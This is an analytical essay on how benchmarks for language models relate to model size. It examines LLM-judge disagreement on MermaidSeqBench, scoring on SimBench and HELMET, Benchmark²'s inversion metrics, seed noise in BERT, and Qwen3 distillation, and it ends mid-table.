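MermaidSeqBench tests whether a model can turn a written description of a software process into a sequence diagram, which shows the messages between users, programs and databases. The model writes the diagram in Mermaid, a text format that software converts into a picture. An expert wrote the first ten diagrams by hand. A language model generated more from these, and the researchers selected and verified 30. A program then expanded the 40 diagrams to 132 by reordering branches and renaming participants.

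Each judge compared a model's diagram with a reference diagram and scored it from 0 to 1 on each of six criteria: syntax, whether the answer contains only Mermaid code, logic, completeness, activation handling (marking when each participant is at work), and error and status tracking. The table shows the results for the Qwen2.5 series in percent. The averages are simple means of the six published scores.

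| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, GPT-OSS as judge | 29.4 | 47.9 | 61.7 | 77.5 | 78.2 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| Average, DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 47.0 | 53.1 | 61.8 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| Logic, GPT-OSS as judge | 13.9 | 30.5 | 46.9 | 70.6 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 83.4 |
| Logic, DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 36.9 | 47.3 | 60.6 | 87.2 | 84.8 | 86.3 | 86.3 |

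Under GPT-OSS, the scores for logic, completeness and containing only Mermaid code rise at every step up in model size, with logic going from 13.91 to 83.38. The other three scores each fall at least once. Under DeepSeek-V3, the 7B model beats the 14B, 32B and 72B models on all six criteria. Shbita and colleagues describe the 14B model as slightly behind on several criteria "before recovering at 32B and 72B", but the 72B model is still 9.2 points behind the 7B model on error and status tracking.

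The researchers conclude that the benchmark is "sensitive to fine-grained performance differences induced by model size". This is convincing for the smaller models. From 0.5B to 7B, the average rises by 48 points with GPT-OSS as the judge and by 40 with DeepSeek-V3, far more than chance could explain. From 7B to 72B, it rises by 7.1 points with GPT-OSS but falls by 4.2 with DeepSeek-V3. The researchers advise relying only on patterns that hold for both judges, and no overall improvement over the 7B model holds for both.

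Chance may account for part of the fall in score when DeepSeek-V3 is the judge. A score near 87 percent on 132 independent tasks could have a standard error as high as 2.9 points, and the error could be higher here because the tasks are variants of only 40 diagrams. But the choice of tasks can't explain why the judges disagree, since both graded the same models on the same tasks.

### How a judge changes a scaling curve

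A simplified pass-or-fail judge shows how this can happen. Let q be the share of a model's diagrams that are good, s the share of good diagrams that the judge accepts, and f the share of bad ones that it accepts. The model's score is then

score = s·q + f·(1 − q) = f + (s − f)·q

If s and f are the same for both models, the measured step is the true step multiplied by s − f. If they differ, the judge's errors can reverse a step or produce one where none exists. Each cell of these invented examples gives the smaller model's figure first, then the larger model's.

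| | Good diagrams | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge halves a real step | 80%, 90% | 95%, 95% | 45%, 45% | 85.0, 90.0 |
| Judge reverses a real step | 80%, 90% | 97%, 85% | 20%, 20% | 81.6, 78.5 |
| Judge creates a step | 70%, 70% | 95%, 95% | 10%, 40% | 69.5, 78.5 |

The second case could arise if larger models add sensible details that the reference diagram lacks and the judge marks them as errors. The third could arise if larger models make mistakes that look more plausible. Either might have happened in MermaidSeqBench. Shbita and colleagues had no diagrams graded by people, so their results don't show which judge is more accurate. They list human grading as future work.

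Software could settle some of the judges' disagreements without a human, because it can check whether a diagram's syntax is valid. The researchers used the Mermaid editor to check the diagrams they selected for the benchmark, but they had the judges score the syntax of the models' answers. The two judges gave Llama 3.1 8B 92 and 69 percent for syntax. For the smallest model from each of three families, DeepSeek-V3 ranked syntax in the order Granite, Llama, Qwen, and GPT-OSS ranked it in the reverse order. Running every answer through the editor would show which judge was wrong about syntax, but it would not settle their disagreement about logic.

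The finance study is probably less prone to this problem. Its judge only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference, often a number or an option letter, which depends less on taste than rating a diagram does. A second judge would still be an easy check.

### A plateau in one family

*SimBench* avoids judge models by comparing models' predictions with survey and experimental data. It asks a model to predict how a group of people answered a question, such as what share of them would divert a runaway train. The score depends on the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages. If P is the human distribution, Q the model's prediction and U an even split between the options, then

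S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q)/TVD(P, U))

A perfect prediction scores 100, and guessing an even split scores 0. Suppose 70 percent of people chose one option and 30 percent the other. A prediction of 60 and 40 is 0.1 away from the truth, half as far as an even split, so it scores 50. A prediction of 95 and 5 is 0.25 away and scores −25. (In practice, the researchers divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula fails when people really did split evenly.)

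They averaged this score over about 13,500 test cases from 20 datasets. They then tested the differences within each family using analysis of variance followed by Tukey's test, which corrects for multiple comparisons. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models gained 16.71 points from 8 to 70 billion parameters, more than they gained from 70 to 405 billion.

In the full results, Gemma 3's score fell negligibly, from 18.62 at 12 billion parameters to 18.33 at 27 billion (p = 0.67). The table of significance tests lists this as a difference of 0.29 points, which looks like a gain.

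This plateau can't be due to too few questions. *SimBench* reports standard errors of about half a point for its top eight models. If Gemma's are similar, the difference between the 12B and 27B models has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the 27B model is unlikely to be more than about a point better.

Since other families kept improving, the two Gemma models are probably about equally good at this task. The Gemma base models' scores support this, falling from 7.66 at 12B to 5.53 at 27B, so the lack of improvement was already there before instruction tuning. One possible cause is distillation, because *XQDT* (2026) describes the Gemma 3 models as learning from larger teacher models during pretraining, but this is only a guess. The 27B model may still be better at other tasks.

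Even within one family, the shape of the curve depends on the stage of training. These are the scores for Qwen2.5:

| | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.84 | 8.75 | 11.92 | 12.27 | 13.34 |
| Instruction-tuned | −12.04 | 6.36 | 20.75 | 23.76 | 27.61 |

From 3B to 72B, the base models gain 4.5 points and the tuned models almost 40. The base models' results alone might suggest that size barely affects scores on the benchmark. Part of the difference arises because the researchers read a base model's prediction from the probabilities it gave each option, but asked a tuned model to write out percentages, which small models may do badly.

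Among the Llama 3.1 base models, the 70B model scored lower than the 8B model, 1.21 against 4.12. The researchers had compressed the 70B model more heavily to fit it on their hardware, storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8. In a separate check on an 8B model, compression from 16 bits to 4 raised the average distance from 0.262 to 0.272. That increase would lower the score by roughly 3 points, about the same as the gap between the two base models. Compression may therefore explain why the 70B model scored lower, but not why it failed to score much higher, as the tuned 70B model did.

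### Using size order to choose a benchmark

Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) used the expected size order to argue for their benchmark, *HELMET*, over other tests of how well models handle very long inputs. The best known of these was the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence in a long text and asks the model to find it. *RULER* (2024) added harder versions with several needles, and tasks such as tracing the value of a variable. InfiniteBench combined retrieval tasks with questions about whole novels. HELMET covers seven kinds of task, including summarising, ranking passages by relevance and answering questions with citations.

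The researchers ran six models on all four benchmarks, with inputs of about 128,000 tokens:

| | Needle in a haystack | RULER | InfiniteBench | HELMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 81.3 | 44.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 75.8 | 39.7 | 49.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100.0 | 86.6 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.3 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100.0 | 80.8 | 51.9 | 54.1 |
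| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 93.3 | 57.1 | 63.8 |

Five of the six models scored at the ceiling of the needle test. On RULER, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 21 points higher than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Llama 3.1 70B scored below the 8B model on both RULER and InfiniteBench. HELMET was the only benchmark on which the larger model scored higher in all three families, and Yen and colleagues took this as evidence that HELMET was more reliable.

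The argument may be circular. If a benchmark counts as reliable because it ranks larger models higher, its results can't also be evidence that larger models handle long inputs better. A benchmark that correctly detected a weakness in a large model would also be judged less reliable than one that missed it.

Yen and colleagues defend their choice in an appendix. They say that no large-scale human study had established the true order and that running one would be too expensive, so they rely on Google's Gemini 1.5 report, in which larger models handled long inputs better than smaller ones in the Gemini, GPT and Claude families. This avoids circular reasoning, because the expected order comes from outside HELMET. But Google's tests were not public, and the three families did not include Llama. The defence therefore supports ranking Gemini Pro above Flash much better than it supports ranking Llama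 70B above 8B.

The individual results also suggest that the two reversals have different causes. Gemini Pro scored 45 percent on the needle test but 100 percent on a similar InfiniteBench task that involved finding a passkey hidden in a long text. It could retrieve a hidden item, so its low scores on the needle test and RULER may well have come from the prompt or the format of its answers.

Llama's reversal on InfiniteBench comes from a single task, looking up a value in a long list of keys and values, where the 8B model scored 55.0 and the 70B model 2.6. The 8B model's average over the nine tasks in the detailed results is 46.7, against 43.7 for the 70B model. Without the lookup task, the 70B model leads 48.9 to 45.6. Both models did well on HELMET's group of retrieval tasks, which includes a similar lookup with two solved examples in the prompt. The score of 2.6 therefore probably understates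 what the 70B model could do.

There is also good evidence that the 70B model really did deteriorate on the longest inputs. These are HELMET's own scores by input length in tokens, including those for answering questions from retrieved passages:

| | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 8B | 56.0 | 54.3 | 52.3 | 52.0 | 46.5 |
| Average, 70B | 61.5 | 61.8 | 61.2 | 58.2 | 49.7 |
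| Retrieved passages, 8B | 70.8 | 68.8 | 66.5 | 65.8 | 59.5 |
| Retrieved passages, 70B | 74.0 | 71.5 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 56.2 |

The 70B model's average lead shrinks from 8.9 points at 32K to 3.2 at 128K. At 128K, the 8B model leads in three of the seven categories: retrieval, questions on retrieved passages, and learning from many examples. These leads are only 2.5 to 4.5 points, so some could be due to chance. But the older RULER scores reprinted in *100-LongBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) show the same decline, with the 70B model falling from 94.8 at 32K to 88.4 at 64K and 66.6 at 128K. RULER's scores for Llama may therefore have been accurate.

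Yen and colleagues treat a reversal in their own HELMET results differently. With inputs of 128K tokens, Qwen2-57B scored 12.7 on retrieved passages and Qwen2-7B scored 47.4. They point out that these inputs were longer than those Qwen2 was trained on, which is a reasonable explanation. But then a reversal on RULER could also come from the models.

The better arguments for HELMET don't depend on comparing model sizes. For example, Llama 3.2 3B answered 2 percent of InfiniteBench's multiple-choice questions correctly with the original prompts and 42 percent with HELMET's clearer ones. The lower score therefore reflects something other than the model's ability to use a long text.

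*How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024), which shares several authors with HELMET, nevertheless uses the size argument. It cites HELMET to dismiss RULER and InfiniteBench as unreliable, partly because of the "unintuitive" result that Llama 70B scored below Llama 8B.

### Long-context benchmarks since 2025

Yang and colleagues also used size order to validate their benchmark. They tested two sizes from each of three families. The larger models generally scored higher, which they took as a sign that the benchmark was reliable. If the benchmark could not distinguish the models, the larger one would still score higher in all three pairs one time in eight.

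Their other contribution shows why this check is weak. They split a model's score into its *base ability*, the average score on short inputs of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, and its relative change at a longer length:

LongScore = (score at the longer length − base ability)/base ability

Qwen2.5-14B scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B on both long inputs (40.7 to 39.8) and short ones (59.1 to 57.4). Both models' scores fell by about 31 percent as inputs grew longer. The larger model's small lead on long inputs therefore reflects its lead on short ones and is weak evidence that it handles long texts better.

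Later work gives less reason to expect larger models to score higher on long inputs. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 tasks built from real documents and found that training for long inputs improved scores more than adding parameters did. It divided the models into three tiers by performance, and Llama 3.1 405B was in the lowest tier with Qwen3-8B. These models come from different developers and generations, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of size within a family. It does show that judging a long-context benchmark by whether the largest models score highest is unreliable.

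*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) similarly found that Llama 3.1 405B scored below much smaller Qwen models. It also found that Llama models lost 13 to 23 percent of their accuracy between 32K and 128K tokens, consistently more than other families. This makes it more plausible that Llama 70B's decline in the 2024 results was real.

Only some RULER tasks can still separate sizes within a family. *Jet-Long* (2026), which proposes a way to extend the input length of existing models, gives results for the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B at 64K tokens. Both scored 100 on three of the 13 tasks. On another, the smaller model scored 1.6 and the larger one 70.8. The overall averages, 64.6 and 82.7, combine tasks where the models tie with tasks where they differ widely.

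A different scoring rule may also make a saturated test useful again. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed one model, Hunyuan-A13B, as it trained on long texts. The model's needle-in-a-haystack accuracy was close to the maximum after 20 billion tokens and stayed at 100 percent after 50 billion, a plateau the paper calls "deceptive saturation". The probability the model gave to the correct answer agreed much better than accuracy did with its results on other tasks.

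### The finance pattern in other fields

Some of the long-context results closely resemble those of the finance study, in which Qwen3 models scored almost the same on public tests but far apart on specialised ones. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B both scored 100 at every length on the needle test, which is easy and widely used. On harder tasks at 32K tokens, the 70B model led by 4 points on questions about retrieved passages (70.9 to 66.5), 17 on ranking passages (60.2 to 43.4) and 29 on answers with citations (40.1 to 10.9).

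The parallel is incomplete because scores on the needle test are at the maximum possible, while the public finance scores levelled off at about 87 percent. The harder long-context tasks also differ from the needle test in complexity rather than in the professional knowledge they require.

Mathematics offers a more direct comparison with the finance results, because *Soohak* (2026) tested the same model family. Mathematicians wrote its questions, which include a Mini set and a much harder Challenge set. The score is the percentage of questions that a model solves in at least one of three attempts:

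| | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.7B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 35.75 | 46.30 | 60.68 | 66.38 | 70.80 |
| Challenge | 2.94 | 5.59 | 8.82 | 12.06 | 15.29 |

Scores on both sets rise with each step up in model size. The Challenge percentages are consistent with a set of 340 questions, which would mean each step adds only 9 to 11 correct answers. The last step, from 14B to 32B, would then be about 1.7 standard errors by Wang's rule, so the Challenge set doesn't clearly separate those two models. The rise across the whole series is far too large to be due to chance.

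In log-odds, which allow comparison with the finance results, the gain from 8B to 32B is 0.45 on the Mini set and 0.62 on the Challenge set. Over the same range, the gain was 0.55 on the exam-like finance tests, 0.36 on the trading tests and 0.16 on the public ones. Both mathematics sets therefore resemble the specialised finance tests. But *Soohak* is a new benchmark, and its size comparison doesn't include an older public one, so it can't show whether public mathematics tests would have produced smaller gains.

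The question remains open for medicine, law and programming. MermaidSeqBench is a specialised software test, but Shbita and colleagues did not run the same model series on an established programming benchmark. A fair comparison in any of these fields would run one model family on both an older public test and a newer specialised one, with the same prompts and scoring rule, and report how many questions in each could separate the models.

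Every model would also need a token limit high enough to finish its answers. *Soohak* includes the largest model from the finance series, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507. On the Mini set, this model scored 67.66, below the 71.23 of a 30-billion-parameter model from the same update. With a higher limit of 81,920 tokens, its score rose to 70.23, which suggests that the original limit had cut off some of its answers. Without the second run, the larger model would have appeared to be worse at mathematics.

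## Questions that smaller models answer and larger ones miss

An *inversion* is a question that a smaller model answers correctly and a larger model of the same family gets wrong. An average score doesn't show which questions are inversions, or which ones only the larger model answers correctly.

When a smaller model outscores larger ones on a question, the question may be faulty. In one GSM8K problem, a man staples 30 reports every 15 minutes from 8 in the morning until 11 at night. The correct answer is 1,800, but the reference answer is 360 because its solution counts only the three hours to 11 in the morning. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, gave the problem to each of six Qwen3 models 20 times. The 8B, 14B and 32B models answered 1,800 every time and scored zero, while the 1.7B model answered 360 in 19 of 20 attempts and scored 95 percent.

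Sound questions produce inversions too. The smaller model may have guessed correctly, the larger one may have made a chance error, or the larger one may really be worse at that question. How well inversions measure a benchmark's quality depends on how many of them are caused by faults in the questions.

### The Benchmark² metrics

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, used inversions to grade 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. They ran 11 models from four families: three sizes each of Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, and two of Llama 3.1. This gives ten within-family pairs to compare on every question. The inversion rate is the share of these comparisons that are inversions, and *capability alignment deviation* (CAD) is

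CAD = e^(−12 × inversion rate)

A higher CAD is better, despite the name, and 1 means no inversions. Qian and colleagues chose the multiplier 12 mainly because it clearly separated good benchmarks from bad ones. They consider a CAD above 0.6 good (an inversion rate below 4.3 percent) and a CAD below 0.4 a significant problem (a rate above 7.6 percent).

Solving the formula for the inversion rate gives −ln(CAD)/12. The last column of this table shows the rate we would expect from the models' published scores if their right and wrong answers were independent.

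| | CAD | Inversion rate | Rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 0.87 | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.85 | 1.4% | 7.1% |
| MATH-500 | 0.62 | 4.0% | 13.4% |
| OmniMath (olympiad mathematics) | 0.61 | 4.1% | 6.9% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 0.43 | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.36 | 8.5% | 14.3% |
| SocialIQA | 0.23 | 12.2% | 19.9% |

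The 8.5 percent inversion rate for MMLU-Pro is probably a mistake. Qian and colleagues give a CAD for each family, and on MMLU-Pro these run from 0.51 to 0.57, which correspond to inversion rates of 4.7 to 5.6 percent. The overall rate is a weighted average of the four family rates, so it can't be above 5.6 percent. It should be about 5.0 percent, which would move MMLU-Pro from second worst to sixth worst. The other 14 scores match their family figures. The paper's 95 percent confidence intervals are harder to explain, since 14 of the 15 CAD scores lie outside their intervals. SocialIQA, for example, scores 0.23 with an interval of 0.47 to 0.51.

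A second metric, the *discriminability score*, measures how far apart a benchmark places the models:

DS = (σ/s̄) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the models' scores and s̄ is their mean. AIME 2024 gets 0.74 and MATH-500 only 0.16, although their standard deviations are similar (14.8 and 11.9 points). Most of the difference comes from dividing by the mean, which is 19 percent on AIME and 71 percent on MATH-500.

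The formula also ignores chance error. AIME has 30 questions, so a single question is worth 3.3 points, and the formula counts two models that differ by that much as meaningfully different. The standard error of a typical score is about 7 points on AIME and 2 on MATH-500. Relative to chance error, the models' scores are spread almost three times as widely on MATH-500 as on AIME.

Qian and colleagues combine these two metrics with a third, a benchmark's average rank correlation with others in its field, and give CAD the most weight. AIME 2024 ranks first of the 15 benchmarks on the combined score.

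### Inversions on sound questions

AIME produced only four inversions in 300 comparisons. This is weak evidence that its questions are good, because an inversion requires the smaller model to answer a question correctly. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B solved none of the AIME questions, so the three of the ten pairs in which one of them was the smaller model could not produce an inversion, however bad the questions were.

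OmniMath is a more extreme case. Qian and colleagues describe the Llama pair's CAD of 0.98 on it as near-perfect. But the 8B model solved only 0.2 percent of the questions, so the inversion rate could not have exceeded that. It was about 0.17 percent, so the 70B model missed most of the few questions that the 8B model solved.

Very easy tests have the same advantage, because the larger model seldom fails. If the smaller model's accuracy is p_S and the larger one's is p_L, the inversion rate can't exceed either p_S or 1 − p_L.

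Between these extremes, guessing alone can produce many inversions. Suppose a small model guesses on a four-option test and scores 25 percent, while a large one scores 70 percent. If their results are independent, the inversion rate is

p_S × (1 − p_L) = 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5 percent

That gives a CAD of 0.41, barely above the level that Qian and colleagues treat as a significant problem, without a single faulty question.

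The same questions tend to be hard for all real models, so their results are not independent. All seven benchmarks in the table therefore have fewer inversions than would be expected if results were independent, but the proportion varies a lot. CAD partly measures difficulty, since MATH-500 and OmniMath have almost the same CAD, but MATH-500 has 30 percent of the expected inversions and OmniMath has 60 percent, about the same proportion as SocialIQA.

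SocialIQA has the worst CAD in every family, which Qian and colleagues attribute to "inherent design issues". They may be right, but noise alone would produce many of its inversions. Under Wang's rule for paired noise, two equally good models that score 50 percent will each correctly answer about 12.5 percent of questions that the other misses. The two larger Qwen2.5 models scored 52.2 and 52.8 percent on SocialIQA. Across all ten pairs, the rule predicts an inversion rate of about 8 percent, and the observed rate is 12 percent. The excess could come from bad questions or from guessing, since SocialIQA offers only three options and the rule underestimates noise when models score close to chance.

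The models' answers may also have been partly random. Qian and colleagues write that they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, but their appendix lists a temperature of 0.7. If the appendix is correct, each comparison rests on one randomly sampled answer from each model. If a smaller model had a 60 percent chance of solving a question and a larger one had an 80 percent chance, only the smaller model would solve it 12 percent of the time.

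### Removing questions that break the size order

Qian and colleagues then built shorter benchmarks from the questions that scored best on CAD and discriminability, keeping about 35 percent of the total. They required each question to have a CAD above 0.15, which allows at most one inversion in the question's ten comparisons, and 16 percent of the questions failed. A threshold that allowed no inversions would have removed 42 percent, and it is hard to believe that so many questions are faulty.

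The shortened benchmarks ranked the models much as the full ones did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.93. But random selection achieved 0.91 ± 0.04, and choosing questions of medium difficulty also achieved 0.93, so the agreement is weak evidence for CAD. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) similarly found that a method based on random subsets outperformed more elaborate ones by the most when only a few models' results were available for choosing questions.

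CAD made the rankings more stable. When Qian and colleagues drew repeated samples of questions, the average correlation between the resulting rankings was 0.69 for CAD, compared with 0.59 for random selection and 0.51 for selecting questions of medium difficulty. However, removing questions that contradict the size order should make rankings more stable whether or not that order is correct.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Two models are equally good and score 50 percent each:

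| | Before filtering | After removing inversions |
|---|---|---|
| Both models correct | 37.5% | 42.9% |
| Only the larger correct | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| Only the smaller correct | 12.5% | 0% |
| Neither correct | 37.5% | 42.9% |
| Larger model's score | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Smaller model's score | 50.0% | 42.9% |

The filter created a 14-point gap between equal models. If the inversions came from random variation in the models' answers, the gap would disappear when the models answered the remaining questions again.

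The effect may also extend to comparisons between model families. Qwen3-8B had the second-highest average on the full benchmarks but fell to fourth on the filtered ones, behind Qwen2.5-72B and the 32B DeepSeek model. The filter never compares these models directly, but it is more likely to keep questions that large models in general get right.

Qian and colleagues checked the method on three Qwen2.5 base models that they had not used to choose the questions. In the ranking of all 14 models, these three moved by an average of one place overall and kept their places in mathematics. The test was lenient because the base models' average scores on the full benchmarks were 3.9, 30.6 and 47.2 percent, so far apart that almost any large selection of questions would have kept them in order. Two of the three are also untuned versions of models the researchers had used to choose the questions.

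The gaps between sizes are more informative. These are differences in average score, in points:

| | Full benchmarks | Filtered benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 1.5B to 7B | 18.8 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B to 72B | 12.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Base, 1.5B to 7B | 26.7 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Base, 7B to 32B | 16.6 | 27.9 |

Both gaps roughly doubled for the models used to choose the questions, but for the held-out models the upper gap grew by two thirds and the lower one shrank. So the filter finds some questions that separate new models better, but part of its apparent success comes from testing it on the same models used to choose the questions. The check also can't show how the filter behaves when the expected order is wrong, because the larger base models were clearly better to begin with.

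Hu and colleagues ran a more demanding test of a similar method. They chose 100 questions from each of six benchmarks and measured how much more these questions separated neighbouring Qwen3 models than the full benchmark did. When they used the Qwen3 models themselves to choose the questions, the separation was 2.9 times as large on GPQA (graduate-level science) and 6.1 times as large on PopQA (short factual questions). When they used a mixture of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models instead, the figures fell to 1.5 and 3.3, so more than half of the extra separation disappeared but a useful amount remained.

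### Real losses and training noise

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues worked out how to tell real inversions from chance ones in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021), five years before Benchmark². They studied five sizes of BERT, from Mini (4 layers) to Large (24 layers). BERT is an early language model that researchers fine-tuned separately for each task. The main task in the study, MNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

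In a comparison of one model per size, BERT-Base was right and BERT-Large, the next size up, was wrong on 4.5 percent of the questions. But two copies of BERT-Base fine-tuned with different random seeds disagreed on about 8 percent of the questions, while their overall accuracy differed by only 0.1 points. Each copy therefore beat the other on about 4 percent of the questions, even though they were the same size.

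To reduce the effect of this noise, Zhong and colleagues pretrained ten models of each size and fine-tuned each one five times, which produced 50 models per size. Their method then has four steps.

1. For each question, calculate the share of large models and the share of small models that answer correctly, and subtract the second from the first.
2. Count the questions on which this difference is at or below some negative threshold t.
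3. Form two new groups, each half small models and half large ones, and count again. Any differences between these groups are due to chance.
4. Subtract the second count from the first. They proved that, on average, the result is no larger than the true number of questions on which large models do worse.

On 4.22 percent of MNLI questions, the BERT-Large models' accuracy was at least 40 points lower than the BERT-Mini models' (t = −0.4). The mixed groups differed that much on 0.35 percent. At least 3.9 percent of the questions were therefore real losses for BERT-Large, even though its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. Between BERT-Base and BERT-Large, the method confirmed losses on only 1.2 percent of questions, whereas the simple comparison showed 4.5 percent. The 1.2 percent is a minimum, so some of the other apparent losses may also be real.

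Most real losses were on questions with correct labels. Zhong and colleagues read a sample of the clearest cases, in which BERT-Mini was almost always right and BERT-Large almost always wrong, mixed with ordinary questions so that the person checking them didn't know which were which. On MNLI, two thirds of the clear cases had correct labels, 9 percent had wrong labels and 17 percent had debatable ones. Among ordinary questions, 5 percent had wrong labels and 5 percent had debatable ones. The results were similar on two other tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and spotting duplicate questions. They could find no pattern in the correctly labelled questions that BERT-Large got wrong.

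### Repeated answers from current models

Hu and colleagues offer the closest recent counterpart. They collected 20 answers per question from six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and six of Qwen2.5. For each question they compared the models' accuracies, c₁ to c₆, with the best-fitting sequence that never falls as the models improve, c̃₁ to c̃₆. With T answers per model, the mismatch is

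D = 2T × Σ KL(cᵢ ‖ c̃ᵢ)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the fitted accuracy accounts for the observed one. On the stapling problem, the six models gave the reference answer 6, 19, 3, 0, 0 and 0 times out of 20. The best non-falling fit is a flat line at 23 percent, and D is 81. Hu and colleagues flag a question if random variation in the answers would produce a D that large at most 5 percent of the time.

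| Questions flagged | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| MMLU | 31.8% | 26.8% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 25.3% | 25.8% |
| PopQA | 20.0% | 20.3% |
| GSM8K | 8.9% | 3.8% |
| MATH | 8.2% | 4.3% |

Chance alone could flag up to about 5 percent of questions, so the Qwen2.5 results on GSM8K and MATH may include few questions on which smaller models really do better than larger ones. The rates on the other benchmarks are too high for random variation in the answers to explain.

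Some flagged questions are faulty. One MMLU question lists both "irrelevant conclusion" and "ignoratio elenchi", the Latin name for the same fallacy, but accepts only the English name. Qwen3-4B always chose the English name and scored 100 percent, while the 14B model always chose the Latin one and scored zero. Hu and colleagues describe only one such case per benchmark, however, and don't report what share of the flagged questions were faulty.

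Their results also show that the method's decisions change when it has less data. With only three of the six Qwen3 sizes, including the smallest and the largest, 66 to 95 percent of decisions on whether to flag a question stayed the same, depending on the benchmark and the middle model. With all six sizes but five answers instead of 20, the range was 65 to 94 percent. Benchmark² used at most three sizes per family and one answer per question from each model.

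Asking a model the same question 20 times doesn't remove the noise that Zhong and colleagues measured, because there is still only one trained model of each size. If Qwen3-14B has a quirk that another training run would not have produced, any question it affects can look like an exception to the size order. The repeated Pythia runs would allow an analysis like the BERT one, but only for small models.

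### How many inversions come from faulty questions

*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct recent estimate of how often the larger model is really wrong when only the smaller one is marked correct. The study compared sizes within four families of models that answer questions about images, and looked at these inversions in categories where the smaller model was ahead by at least five questions. Three of the researchers independently checked 127 inversions. By majority vote, 84 percent were real mistakes by the larger model, and 16 percent involved a wrong reference answer or an ambiguous question. Each model answered each question only once, so some of the real mistakes might not recur if the questions were asked again.

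Many of these mistakes also depended on the prompt. When Saxena and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, the larger models corrected 43.5 percent of them. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that asking for short answers instead helped large models on text questions. On 115 of 1,485 questions, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion, and asking for short answers cut the gap from 44 points to 15. But Hakim chose these 115 questions because large models had done badly on them, so almost any change of prompt would probably have raised the large models' scores.

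Response patterns can reveal faulty questions much more reliably when they come from many models. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used results from 40 to 91 models per benchmark to look for questions whose results correlated weakly or negatively with those on the other questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends a similar check, which is possible only if developers publish results for each question, not just averages.

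Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions on each of nine benchmarks and found faults in up to 84 percent of them. The faults included grading errors, such as a GSM8K scorer that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The share of suspicious questions that had real faults rose with the number and variety of models, and Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Benchmark² used 11 models from four families, one of which consists of Qwen models trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

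Truong et al. and Hu et al. both use the flags to decide which questions a person should read. That seems a better use of inversions than deleting questions automatically, since most of the inversions researchers have checked came from sound questions.

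## When a larger model is not a better one

When a smaller model beats a larger one on individual questions, it matters little to a size comparison if the larger model is still better overall. Whether the larger model is better depends partly on how the developer trained each size. On some tests, a larger model scores lower because it really does behave worse.

### How Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models

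Qwen3 consists of six dense models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B. All eight went through the same three stages of pretraining, on about 36 trillion tokens. Their post-training differed. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), only the 32B and 235B models went through a full four-stage process, with two stages for reasoning and two for direct answers and general skills. The other six learned from these larger models by distillation, in two phases:

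1. In *off-policy distillation*, the teacher models write answers, some with reasoning and some without, and the student learns to reproduce them.
2. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own answers. Training then brings its probabilities for each next token closer to those of the 32B or 235B model, by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.

The second phase gives the student far more information than a mark for the final answer would. If the student assigns a token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher assigns it 90 percent, training pushes the student towards 90 percent, even if the student's final answer was already correct.

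The Qwen team compared this phase with reinforcement learning on the 8B model. Both versions started from the end of the first phase and trained only on mathematics and programming problems. The table gives their scores and those of the finished 32B model, in percent. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU.

| | 8B after first phase | With reinforcement learning | With on-policy distillation | Finished 32B |
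|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 81.4 |
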